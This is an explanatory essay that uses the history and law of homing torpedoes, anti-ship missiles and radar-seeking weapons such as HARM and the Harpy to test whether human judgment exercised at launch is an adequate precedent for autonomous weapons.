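# Homing and Fire-and-Forget Weapons as Precedent for Human Judgment Exercised at Launch

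## What does it mean for human judgment to end at launch?

A fire-and-forget weapon is a guided weapon that needs no human input after launch to reach its target. Navies had homing torpedoes of this kind by 1943. Air forces and armies later adopted missiles that steer towards heat, radar reflections or radio emissions, and then loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that can wait or search over an area before they attack. No treaty bans these weapons as a class.

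Since 2014, governments have met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss autonomous weapon systems, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some critics want a person to be able to intervene until the moment of attack. Defenders reply that soldiers have been firing weapons they can't control after launch for eighty years, so human judgment may lawfully end at launch. The strength of that reply depends on what the person had decided before firing, which differs a good deal from one weapon to the next.

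### One missile shot

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot's computer, using mostly radar data, marks a contact as a possible target. The pilot has no image of the contact, but knows its altitude and airspeed, has the result of an electronic check on whether it is friendly, and has a general sense of the battle. The pilot decides from this information that the aircraft should be shot down, and fires. After launch, the pilot can neither steer the missile nor call it back, and it closes on a target and explodes.

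Machines supplied much of what the pilot knew, so the human judgment here is more limited than the term suggests. It is also partly a forecast, because the pilot judges the situation at launch and relies on it still holding at impact. With an air-to-air missile, the forecast has to hold only for a short flight, but Scharre and Horowitz note that a cruise missile can fly for several hours.

Losing control of a weapon at launch is not new. The same two writers point out that nobody could call back a stone from a sling, and that what is new is the data link that lets someone abort or redirect a weapon in flight. But the moment of launch is worth arguing about for homing missiles because one that loses its intended target may steer itself to a different one, whereas an arrow that misses hits whatever is in its path.

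### Seeker, acquisition basket and target profile

The steering depends on the seeker, the sensor and processor that detect and follow a target. Passive seekers pick up noise, heat or radio signals that the target gives off, while active seekers send out their own signal, usually radar, and detect its reflection.

A seeker can search only part of the sky or sea. The area it covers when it switches on, within which it may acquire a target, is called the acquisition basket. Anything outside that area is safe for the moment, so the person who fires can do a good deal to control what the weapon might attack by choosing where and when the seeker switches on.

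Within the basket, the weapon compares what it senses with a stored description called the target profile. The profile can be very crude, such as the sound of a ship's propeller, or it can be a library of signatures for particular vehicles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes software that compares each possible target with a library of approved ones and starts an attack only if it finds a match. The paper, by Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, is probably the fullest published case for relying on the older weapons as precedent.

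A target profile can contain only what a sensor can measure. A sensor cannot measure whether something is an "enemy" or a "military objective", and features it can detect, such as propellers, are also found on merchant ships. A person therefore has to connect the measurable pattern to the legal category, and with a fire-and-forget weapon they have to do so before launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that because the surroundings partly trigger an autonomous weapon's attack, the people who configure and use the weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time.

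### Four arrangements

With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking the target when the person fires. The person's judgment ends at launch and applies to that specific target, which the weapon then only has to follow. If the weapon hits the wrong target, the most likely reason is that the person chose the wrong one, although a decoy can also draw the seeker away.

In lock-on after launch at a known target, the person knows of a particular ship or aircraft, but it lies beyond the seeker's range, so the weapon flies to a point and only then switches its seeker on. In this version of the pilot's shot, the missile carries no data about the particular aircraft and will home in on whatever fits its parameters. The pilot keeps the choice of target by firing so that only the intended aircraft should be in the basket, the area the seeker covers, when the seeker switches on. Judgment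 still ends at launch, but the pilot must now also judge what else might be there. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, classes this arrangement as "semi-autonomous" where tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the basket, but it does not require a guarantee.

A person may also launch a weapon without choosing a particular target. Scharre and Horowitz describe loitering munitions that fly a search pattern looking for a class of target, such as enemy radars, ships or tanks, and dive on the first one that fits. Human judgment still ends at launch, as it does with the pilot's missile, but the operator has approved a description, an area and a length of time rather than a specific target, and has to rely on those three limits to keep the weapon from hitting anything else. According to Work, a human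 chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a human activates it.

In the newest arrangement, lock-on from a drone's video feed, an operator flies the drone by live video and selects a target on the screen, which the drone then pursues on its own. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, gives the American Switchblade 600 as an example. Earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after the data link failed, although operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. Human judgment ends at lock-on, well after launch and perhaps very shortly before impact. In some ways this is the best-informed judgment of the four, because the operator is looking at the target. That remains true only if the automation is limited to terminal guidance, the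 steering in the last part of the flight. If the software could also pick a new target after losing sight of the first, the drone would become a search weapon, and an outside observer could not tell the difference.

### This object, this group, this category

It therefore matters both when judgment ends and what the person has specified by then. A person can specify one of three things: an object (that aircraft), a group of objects (those four aircraft flying together) or a category (any aircraft of that type found in this area).

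The directive's main distinction is between a specific group of targets and a category of targets. Its examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a given model of tank, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects "those tanks" but not if the operator selects "tanks of that model".

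Attacks on groups of targets already leave a real choice to the weapon. Work's example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that guides itself to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each able to pick out and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. It can cover an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet. No person decides which munition hits which vehicle, but the Pentagon still calls the weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

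Groups do not stay together, however. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the formation the commander approved or are now hunting for any tanks. The directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be. The drones could hardly distinguish the formation's tanks from another unit's, since both match the same target profile. The targets are a group because of what the person who launched the weapon knew about them, and that knowledge stays true only if the basket is small enough and the flight short enough. Enlarging the basket or lengthening the flight gradually turns an attack on a group into an attack on a category, even though the weapon is unchanged.

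This line is set by American policy and may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to a letter expressing concern from US senator Gallego (2026) to the defense secretary. No revised text seems to have appeared.

### What the law asks

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, has no article on homing weapons. The relevant rules are general, and their fullest statement is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

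Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective or that uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one. Its rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The word "specific" is hard to apply to search weapons. A ship on a radar screen is clearly a specific objective, but it is much less clear whether "any air-defence radar in this valley" is specific enough.

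Article 57, which Queguiner treats as the primary source on precautions in attack, requires constant care to spare civilians, a choice of means and methods that minimizes incidental harm, and target verification, which means doing everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. Queguiner quotes the article's opening, which places the duty to verify on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 also obliges them to call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military one. Nobody can do that after a fire-and-forget launch, so the attacker has to do whatever the law demands by the time of launch.

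Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions in operations at sea or in the air, whereas the general standard is "all feasible" precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law on cyber operations, describes this contrast. Attacks from the sea or air against targets on land fall under the general standard. The duty that applies to torpedoes and anti-ship missiles, the oldest part of the precedent, is therefore slightly different from the one that applies to a weapon that seeks vehicles near a village.

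Long before any battle, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and few publish the results. A favourable review is therefore evidence of one government's view of one weapon in its expected use.

Several states with a large stake in these weapons never joined the Protocol. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Israel makes the Harpy, the best-known weapon that searches for radars by itself. The United States has refused to ratify the treaty since 1986. One particular concern was that it might give non-state fighters the privileges of regular soldiers,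 according to the ILA American Branch (2016), the US arm of the International Law Association.

Customary law binds even states that have not joined the Protocol, which limits the effect of staying out. Boulanin and colleagues match the Protocol's main provisions with rules in the International Committee of the Red Cross's widely accepted 2005 study of custom: rules 1 and 7 for distinction, rule 14 for proportionality and rules 15 to 19 for precautions. Article 36's place in customary law is less certain because lawyers disagree on whether custom requires weapons reviews, though the Pentagon carries them out under its own policy.

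Boulanin and colleagues find that states and experts disagree about whether the law requires a human being to do the judging. On one view, the law regulates effects, and an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other view, the law also requires evaluations by human beings. People who hold the first view have no particular reason to care when human judgment ends, provided the results are foreseeable. For people who hold the second, the main question is how long before impact a person may finish judging.

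### The argument from precedent

According to Work, American forces have used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, have found them reliable and safe, and "long ago gave weapons their proxy" to finish an engagement. Building on this practice, Work proposes that once a person has begun a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further oversight. Work considers human judgment sufficient if the attack is lawful and the sequence ties directly to a deliberate human decision.

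There are also practical reasons to let human judgment end at launch. The CBU-105's munitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising each of them would take 40 operators. Work also fears that a strict rule would push commanders back to unguided weapons, and notes that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the target.

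Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fire-and-forget weapons act without a human after launch.
2. These weapons are lawful.
3. Therefore human judgment exercised at launch can be enough.
4. Therefore it can be enough for newer weapons too, including those that search larger areas, for longer, for targets that are harder to recognise.

Premise 1 is true, but "act" can mean anything from following an object that a person has picked to choosing one that no person knew about. The lawfulness in premise 2 is limited. Lawyers distinguish between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a given use of it is unlawful, and the absence of a ban bears only on the first question. A lawful torpedo can still be used unlawfully, for example to sink a hospital ship.

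Step 3 is fairly safe if "can" means only that judgment at launch is sometimes enough, which follows if the pilot's shot is lawful. But judgment at launch may have been enough here because the pilot had good reason to think the basket would contain nothing but the target. In that case, the precedent covers judgment at launch only when it is backed by such a reason.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, where the people who know the history best are more careful than the slogan. Scharre and Horowitz claim continuity with seventy years of practice only for weapons that engage targets a person has chosen. They put search weapons in a separate class and in 2015 could find only one loitering munition in operation, the Harpy. Work's principles are broader and count activating a weapon that picks its own targets as a human decision like any other. But Work also accepts that such weapons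 have a higher risk of hitting the wrong thing, and reports that Pentagon leaders refused to field one of them, a small cruising munition called LOCAAS, because they thought that risk too great. The US Navy did field a search weapon in the 1980s, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, but retired it without ever firing it in combat. Most of the eighty years of American experience is therefore with attacks on specific objects and groups, and the combat record for attacks on categories of target is far shorter.

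## How did homing torpedoes and anti-ship missiles become accepted?

The only treaty rule on torpedoes predates homing torpedoes. Governments adopted Hague Convention VIII in 1907, mainly to restrict naval mines, whose unrestricted use in the Russo-Japanese War had endangered merchant ships. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) points out that the Convention mentions torpedoes only once. Article 1(3) forbids the use of "torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark" (text published by the U.S. State Department).

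### A rule about misses

The rule regulates what happens to a torpedo after a miss, but it doesn't limit how a torpedo is guided or who chooses its target. Such limits would have had little effect in 1907, because torpedoes ran straight ahead at a set depth. The danger was that a spent torpedo left floating in a shipping lane would act like a drifting mine. Nasu and Letts report that the drafters hardly discussed torpedoes except to distinguish them from mines. The distinction was technical, since engineers could make a torpedo harmless after a miss, whereas an anchored mine stayed dangerous indefinitely.

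The naval powers gave up very little by accepting the rule. Robertson, in *Modern Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea*, a chapter written around 1990 on the US Navy's legal handbook, explains that loose mines and torpedoes threatened their own ships as much as the enemy's, and that the powers already had the technology to comply. Robertson contrasts this with how unwilling technologically advanced states are to give up effective weapons. The Convention is therefore poor evidence that governments ever considered self-guidance and decided to allow it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the Convention has never strictly applied as binding law in any war since 1907, although it has influenced the customary law on mines.

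Homing also makes it harder to say when a torpedo has missed. A straight-running torpedo has missed once it passes its target, but a homing torpedo may turn, search again and perhaps find a different ship. Nasu and Letts raise this problem for armed underwater vehicles that navigate by themselves, since nobody can say exactly when such a vehicle has missed or finished its run. With an ordinary homing torpedo, the problem lasts only until the torpedo runs out of power, which happens soon. Robertson notes that all American-designed torpedoes then sink to the bottom.

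### Steering by sound

Designers had discussed homing since early in the twentieth century, when torpedoes began to run far enough for small aiming errors to cause misses. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, serious work was not possible before the electronics of the mid-1930s. The homing torpedoes used in combat in the Second World War were passive and steered mostly towards the noise of cavitation, the forming and collapsing of bubbles around a fast-turning propeller.

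The American Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, was a small torpedo that aircraft dropped against submerged submarines. It dived to a preset depth and circled. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around its middle, facing left, right, up and down. Its body partly blocked sound from the far side of each hydrophone, and the torpedo turned towards whichever side was louder. It had to be slow, because a fast torpedo's own noise drowns out the target. According to WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo*, the Mark 24 could keep up 12 knots for about 15 minutes, which gave it a maximum run of about 5,000 metres.

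The weapon's main safety feature was a depth limit. If the torpedo rose above a depth of about 40 feet, its depth control took over from the acoustic steering. This kept it away from surface ships, but also from surfaced submarines. As a further precaution, Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working alongside surface escorts. The precautions were imperfect, and a homing torpedo once chased HMS Biter, a British aircraft carrier.

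The Mark 24 went from a first meeting at Harvard to combat in 17 months. On 14 May 1943 an American patrol plane used one to sink the German submarine U-640. The Naval Submarine League credits the weapon with sinking 37 submarines, about 15 per cent of those that Allied air operations sank between May 1943 and the end of the war.

The German T5 worked on the same principle, but U-boats fired it at the escorts hunting them. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, its designers tuned it to the propeller noise of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots. The site dates its first success to September 1943. Because the T5 could also home on the submarine that fired it, it ran straight for 400 metres before homing began. U-boats also had standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop their engines after firing, according to WW2DB, a history website, which reports speculation that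 U-972 was lost to its own torpedo.

The Americans made a similar weapon, the Mark 27, by adapting the Mark 24 for launch from submarines. They replaced its depth ceiling with a floor to protect the submarine below. Crews fired 106 Mark 27s at enemy escorts, and 33 hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine.

All of these safeguards worked by distance or depth, and none required the torpedo to identify what it was approaching. Submarines were almost the only propeller-driven vessels 40 feet down in the open Atlantic, so the Mark 24's ceiling protected merchant ships as well as Allied destroyers. The T5 and the Mark 27 had no such boundary, because escorts and the merchant ships they protect sail together on the surface. Tuning to an escort's usual speed helped somewhat, but a fast merchant ship may well have sounded much the same.

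Navies had little reason in 1943 to worry that a homing torpedo might hit a merchant ship, since they were sinking merchant ships deliberately. Germany's first homing torpedo, the T4, was designed to attack them, according to NavWeaps. American submarines fired about 14,750 torpedoes during the war, most of them the older straight-running kind, and caused 55 per cent of Japan's shipping losses, according to figures cited by Nasu and Letts. The belligerents may not have thought such attacks lawful. Doswald-Beck (1995), in *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, records an argument among naval lawyers that governments had justified them as reprisals, which implies that they considered them otherwise illegal.

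Homing torpedoes, the oldest part of the precedent, entered service in a war in which the main naval powers had largely stopped trying to spare enemy merchant ships. Their use therefore shows that navies found them effective and could keep them from sinking friendly ships, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone had judged a decision at launch to be good enough to distinguish warships from civilian ships.

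### A torpedo that waits

A person fired the Mark 24 or the T5 at a submarine or ship they believed to be there, and the torpedo ran for minutes. Neither condition applied to the American CAPTOR mine, a Mark 46 homing torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. An aircraft or submarine could lay the mine. When its acoustic sensors detected an enemy submarine within range, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed in on the target.

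Whoever laid a CAPTOR mine could not know whether it would attack a submarine, which one, or when. They chose a place and relied on a target profile. Like a loitering munition that hunts for radars, the mine attacked a category of target. It greatly lengthened the time between human judgment and attack, but it stayed in place instead of roaming in search of a target, and only the torpedo it released moved.

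Robertson concludes that CAPTOR is lawful, and the reasoning shows how little the 1907 rules cover. The Convention's restrictions on mines apply only to "automatic contact mines", so they do not cover CAPTOR, which does not work by contact. The rule on torpedoes does apply, but CAPTOR's Mark 46 torpedo satisfies it by sinking at the end of its run. Robertson's only other test is whether the weapon is indiscriminate. Robertson finds that it is not, because its sensors recognise the acoustic signatures of enemy submarines and a depth limit keeps the torpedo away from surface ships.

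The depth limit is probably the stronger of these two reasons because it works even if the recognition fails. It is the same kind of limit as the Mark 24's ceiling. Recognition by signature depends on good recordings of enemy submarines. It also depends on no neutral navy operating submarines that sound similar, which is hard to guarantee when countries export them. Robertson argues from how the designers meant the mine to work and cites no trials or combat use.

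Nasu and Letts mention a later weapon, the Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, which travels to a chosen spot by itself and waits there for a surface target. Because depth no longer separates its target from civilian traffic, the mine depends much more on its profile and on where people send it.

### Missiles beyond the horizon

Anti-ship missiles raised the same problem at much longer range. Robertson's two main examples are the American Harpoon, with a range of over 90 kilometres, and the Tomahawk, with a range of over 450. Against ships, both use a radar seeker to lock on after launch. Until they lock on, they fly by inertial guidance, calculating their position from their own movements.

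Robertson acknowledges that the missile has limited ability to tell a legitimate target from anything else nearby. The chapter therefore treats the missile as lawful in itself but makes the lawfulness of each use depend on the circumstances. Firing beyond the horizon is entirely proper where little besides legitimate targets is likely to be present. In crowded water, a commander has to weigh the risk to other ships against the importance of the target. The US Navy's handbook at the time permitted such missiles if either their sensors or outside targeting data were good enough for effective target discrimination. The second option matters for the argument about human judgment because it allows a missile with a crude seeker as long as somebody knows enough before launch about what the seeker will find.

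Legal and naval experts considered stricter rules for missiles that strike beyond the horizon or beyond visual range when they drew up the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The manual is influential but binds no state. *Methods and means of warfare at sea* (1995), the institute's official explanation of the manual's chapter on weapons, describes "severe controversy" over these missiles. Some participants wanted specific rules, including duties concerning target-acquisition equipment and a requirement for self-destruct mechanisms. Others thought the general rules on precautions in attack were enough.

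The second group prevailed. Paragraph 78 requires only that navies use missiles "in conformity with the principles of target discrimination" set out elsewhere in the manual. According to the explanation, the manual has no ban on fire-and-forget weapons because they travel too fast for a commanding officer to reconsider after launch.

This is probably the closest that any naval text comes to endorsing judgment that ends at launch, but only on the narrow ground that a chance to reconsider is of little use without time to act on it. That reasoning applies to a Harpoon, which covers 90 kilometres in about six minutes at roughly the speed of an airliner. It applies less well to a Tomahawk, which would take about half an hour to cover 450 kilometres, and not at all to a CAPTOR. It therefore doesn't support ending judgment at launch for slow weapons or those that wait. The participants also did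 not conclude that a decision at launch is always adequate, because paragraph 78 keeps the duty to discriminate.

Paragraph 79 follows the Hague rule on torpedoes with one useful change. It prohibits torpedoes that do not "sink or otherwise become harmless when they have completed their run". Because the duty applies at the end of the run, there is no need to decide when a homing torpedo has missed, and the torpedo can keep searching until the run ends.

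More recent work has left this position much as it was. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College first published in 2023, aims only to restate existing law. James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, reports in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that the 2025 edition has no major doctrinal differences from the first. The changes he lists for the chapter on weapons do not concern torpedoes or missiles, though under one of them the manual now treats the explosive-laden, remotely controlled boats that Russia and Ukraine expend in attacks as weapons rather than warships.

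No state seems to have protested against homing itself, though governments did object to other weapons. Robertson's history covers attempts to restrict submarines and poison gas between the world wars, proposals in the 1970s on incendiary weapons and landmines, and a failed Swedish and Swiss resolution in 1986 against blinding people with lasers. It records no similar campaign against torpedoes or missiles that steer themselves. This suggests that governments did not find homing especially troubling, but the legal weight of their silence is open to dispute.

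Navies still use these weapons. On 4 March 2026 an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate Dena south of Sri Lanka with a single Mark 48 torpedo, killing more than 80 of a crew of about 180, according to the Australian Naval Institute. A Mark 48 can home by itself, but the submarine can also steer it through a wire, so this may not have been a fire-and-forget attack.

### Atlantic Conveyor and Jagvivek

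Two incidents from the 1980s show how a missile can hit a ship that nobody aimed at. *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*, an article on Military.com, recounts how Argentine Exocet missiles sank the British destroyer HMS Sheffield and the Atlantic Conveyor during the Falklands War of 1982. Atlantic Conveyor was a merchant container ship that the British government had taken over to carry helicopters and stores for its forces.

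In the usual account, two Argentine jets each launched an Exocet on 25 May at British ships they had detected by radar. The warships fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that create false radar echoes. The missiles passed the decoys and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff. Twelve men died, and the burning ship later sank. The chaff probably diverted the missiles from the warships, but this is inferred from the order of events.

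As far as anyone can tell, the missiles did not malfunction. Their seekers were designed to home in on a large radar echo, and they did. The pilots had decided to attack some ships in a certain area, and the defenders' decoys then changed which of those ships the missiles would reach. Even a careful pilot could not have predicted that at launch.

Under paragraph 60 of the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship becomes a military objective if it acts as an auxiliary to the armed forces or carries military materials. Atlantic Conveyor was doing both, so the Exocets probably hit a lawful target, though by accident. The ship's cargo had no bearing on why the missiles acquired it, and a neutral freighter of the same size in the same place would have been in just as much danger.

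The second accident happened in peacetime, when conditions should have been much safer. On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon with no explosive warhead at an old hulk used as a target off Hawaii. The missile instead locked on to the Indian merchant ship Jagvivek, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and killed a crewman. The ship, which was bound for Singapore, had to put into Honolulu for repairs.

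The Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) reported that the Navy had closed the area to commercial shipping. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reported that the Navy maintained the ship was in restricted waters and had caused the missile to be "diverted". But the captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said that the ship was following a course the Navy had given it, and that he had been told 40 minutes before the impact that it was clear of the danger area. A second item in the Los Angeles Times reported that a Navy spokesman could not confirm this and promised an investigation.

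The Navy and the captain disagreed about who was to blame for the ship's position, but on either account the people running the exercise were wrong about what the seeker would find. If the Navy was right, a ship had entered a closed area and no one had stopped the launch; if the captain was right, the Navy had misjudged where the danger area ended. Conditions for judgment at launch were otherwise nearly ideal. The pilot had a specific target that could not move away or use decoys, and no enemy was hurrying the decision, but the missile could not distinguish the hulk from a working freighter.

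### The Tomahawk that searched for ships

The anti-ship Tomahawk, which the US Navy introduced in 1982, made it even harder to predict what the seeker would find. A warship steaming at 30 knots can move about 28 kilometres during the missile's half-hour flight, in addition to the distance it has travelled between its last reported position and the launch. The missile therefore had to search for a ship after reaching the expected area, and a wider search made it more likely to find the wrong one. That risk also depends on how many ships are nearby and how well the seeker can tell them apart.

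The best-documented difficulty with the missile, which the Navy retired unused, was finding targets for it. In an article for the naval affairs website CIMSEC, Richard Mosier writes that the ability to target ships beyond the horizon has been insufficient and "largely unresolved" since the Harpoon and the anti-ship Tomahawk entered service. The Navy had few long-range sensors for detecting and tracking ships. A missile that can fly farther than its operator can track ships is hard to fire responsibly, and it may well find no target.

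The targeting problem makes it plausible that the Navy gave up the missile because it might have hit merchant ships, but does not establish that this was the reason. The same gap in knowledge would have made the missile a poor buy even on an ocean with no merchant ships. If the risk to merchant ships was the reason, the withdrawal would be a precedent in the other direction, with a navy rejecting a search weapon because judgment at launch was not good enough. The episode does show that a weapon's range can grow faster than the information available for deciding whether to fire it.

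### Why the sea made acceptance easier

Much of the open ocean is empty, so someone who fires at a warship far from land can often be fairly confident that the seeker will find that ship or nothing. A ship's large metal hull and noisy propellers also stand out from the water, so even the simple seekers of the 1940s could follow it. Nasu and Letts observe that naval warfare is mainly directed at objects and platforms rather than at individuals. A seeker does not have to determine whether a particular sailor is a combatant, as it might with a person on land.

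Merchant ships share nearly all of these features, since they are also large, metal and noisy. They often differ from lawful targets only in their cargo or their crew's behaviour, which a radar seeker cannot detect from an echo. Under the San Remo Manual, for example, a merchant ship can become a military objective by refusing an order to stop, sailing in an enemy convoy or gathering intelligence.

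Doswald-Beck reports that those who favoured wider rules generally agreed that an oil tanker bringing fuel to the enemy's armed forces is a legitimate target, but were less sure about tankers carrying exports. The US Navy's manual of the time accepted attacks on ships that were part of the enemy's "war-sustaining" effort, and its notes gave the example of exports that pay for weapons. The San Remo group rejected that wording as too broad. Two identical tankers, one bringing fuel in and the other carrying exports out, could therefore differ in status, and two navies could disagree about the second. A missile's target profile would match both. Only a person with intelligence about the voyage could tell them apart, and would have to do so before launch.

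Declared zones can partly get around this problem. If civilian ships stay out of an area, a weapon with a crude seeker can do much less harm there, and some San Remo participants thought such separation would ideally be an effective protection. But a zone works only if every ship knows about it and obeys, and Jagvivek was hit on a closed missile range in peacetime. Declaring a zone also doesn't change the status of a ship that sails into it. According to the Newport Manual, Russia must still refrain from attacking civilian and neutral vessels in its Black Sea and Sea of Azov exclusion zone unless they are military objectives.

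In narrow and busy waters, the advantages of the sea mostly disappear. Robertson cites the Iran-Iraq war, when neutral warships and merchant vessels sailed close to those of the combatants in the Persian Gulf, as the clearest warning about long-range missiles. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocets into the American frigate USS Stark, which was there to protect oil tankers. The frigate was a large metal ship, and its radar echo could not show that it was neutral.

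## What did anti-radiation missiles and the Harpy add?

The missiles that hit Atlantic Conveyor, Jagvivek and the Stark steered by radar echoes, which any large metal object returns. An anti-radiation weapon homes on the radio signals that a radar emits. Few things on a battlefield emit such signals, so designers could let these weapons do more of the searching for targets. The operator of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can even launch it without knowing where any enemy radar is.

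### A signal the target has to send

A radar detects aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up their reflections. The pulses have to be strong because only a tiny part of their energy comes back. Anyone in the beam with a suitable receiver can detect them. An anti-radiation seeker is a passive receiver that steers the weapon towards the source of the pulses.

Armed forces record in advance the frequency and other characteristics that distinguish one type of radar from another, and these records serve as the target profile. According to The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation news site, computers on the launching aircraft use such records to sort the emissions they receive into known types. Specialised American reconnaissance aircraft gather much of the data.

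This profile comes unusually close to the legal test for a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its use, if that use contributes effectively to military action and destroying the object offers a definite military advantage. A fire-control radar emits because somebody is using it to track aircraft for missiles to hit, whereas a merchant ship's propeller makes much the same noise whatever the ship is carrying. The radar's emission is itself the military activity, and hardly any civilian equipment produces a similar signal. The profile is less reliable for radars that only watch the sky, because airports use those too.

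Radar crews can protect themselves from an anti-radiation missile by switching off their radar. The missile then has no signal to follow, but the radar can't guide the defenders' missiles either, so the attacker benefits even without a hit. Air forces call this suppression. It lasts only until the crew switches the radar on again, which gave designers a reason to build weapons that could wait.

### From Shrike to ALARM

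The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The US Air Force responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft exposed itself to a missile battery so that others could target the battery. At first, their main anti-radiation missile was the Shrike, which entered service in the mid-1960s. The crew had to find an active radar, turn towards it and fire while the seeker was receiving its signal. The Shrike therefore locked on to a single known emitter before launch, and it lost guidance if that radar stopped transmitting.

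The U.S. Navy's *Navy Training System Plan for the AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1999) traces the next missile, usually called HARM, to the Shrike and to a larger missile, the Standard ARM. HARM entered service in 1984, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2020), which credits it with finding and destroying a target with "minimum aircrew input". How much the crew contributes depends on the launch mode. *HARM Missile*, a US Navy training text, lists three:

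- In self-protect mode, the missile attacks a radar that poses an immediate threat to the aircraft.
- In target-of-opportunity mode, it attacks a particular radar that matters to the battle.
- In pre-briefed mode, the crew programs it to fly to the vicinity of "known or expected targets" and attack once it locks on.

In the first two modes, the person is still firing at a particular emitter. Pre-briefed mode allows lock-on after launch, so a crew can fire at a place where intelligence officers expect a radar to be, before that radar has emitted anything. The crew chooses only a place and a kind of signal, so the missile may attack a different radar of a suitable type if one is operating there.

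Technicians may also have made part of the choice before the pilot knew what the mission would be, because tuning a HARM's seeker fixed part of its target profile. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* reports that technicians had to tune the first HARM seekers to likely threats at a maintenance depot, so every base or ship kept a stock of differently tuned ones.

The Royal Air Force first used the British ALARM missile in the 1991 Gulf War and retired it in 2013. If the target radar went silent, the missile could climb, open a parachute and hang beneath it with its seeker still searching for signals. When a radar came on below, the missile dropped the parachute and dived. Whoever fired an ALARM in this mode had approved an attack on any matching radar that switched on in a certain area during the next few minutes, whether or not it was the one that had prompted the launch.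 The wait could not last longer because the missile was sinking under its parachute.

### A Harpy mission

The Harpy has wings and an engine, so it can wait in the air for hours. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing it in the 1980s, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), which describes 24 loitering munitions from public sources. IAI's text, quoted in the catalogue, describes an aircraft that flies by itself to a "pre-defined 'Loitering Area'", searches there for radars and breaks off an attack if its target shuts down. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a trade-press account from about 2006, describes this sequence in more detail.

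Soldiers at a ground control station plan the mission and program each Harpy with a route and a patrol area. They test it, and a rocket launches it from a canister on a truck. It then flies without help. Its seeker continuously scans for radar signals along and to either side of its path. When it detects a signal, the software compares it with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives almost vertically and explodes just above the antenna. If the radar switches off first, the Harpy can pull out of the dive and resume its patrol. If it finds no target, it destroys itself over a designated area at the end of its mission.

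People choose the area, the time of launch, the contents of the library and the place where an unused weapon comes down, but they don't choose which radar the Harpy attacks. If two hostile radars are operating in the area, the software's ranking determines which one it attacks first.

The Harpy's ability to break off an attack does not satisfy the duty to cancel in Article 57, because it breaks off when it loses the radar's signal, which has no bearing on whether the target is lawful. It would continue towards a radar that was still transmitting even if the crew had just surrendered. It would also abandon an attack on a lawful target that had stopped transmitting.

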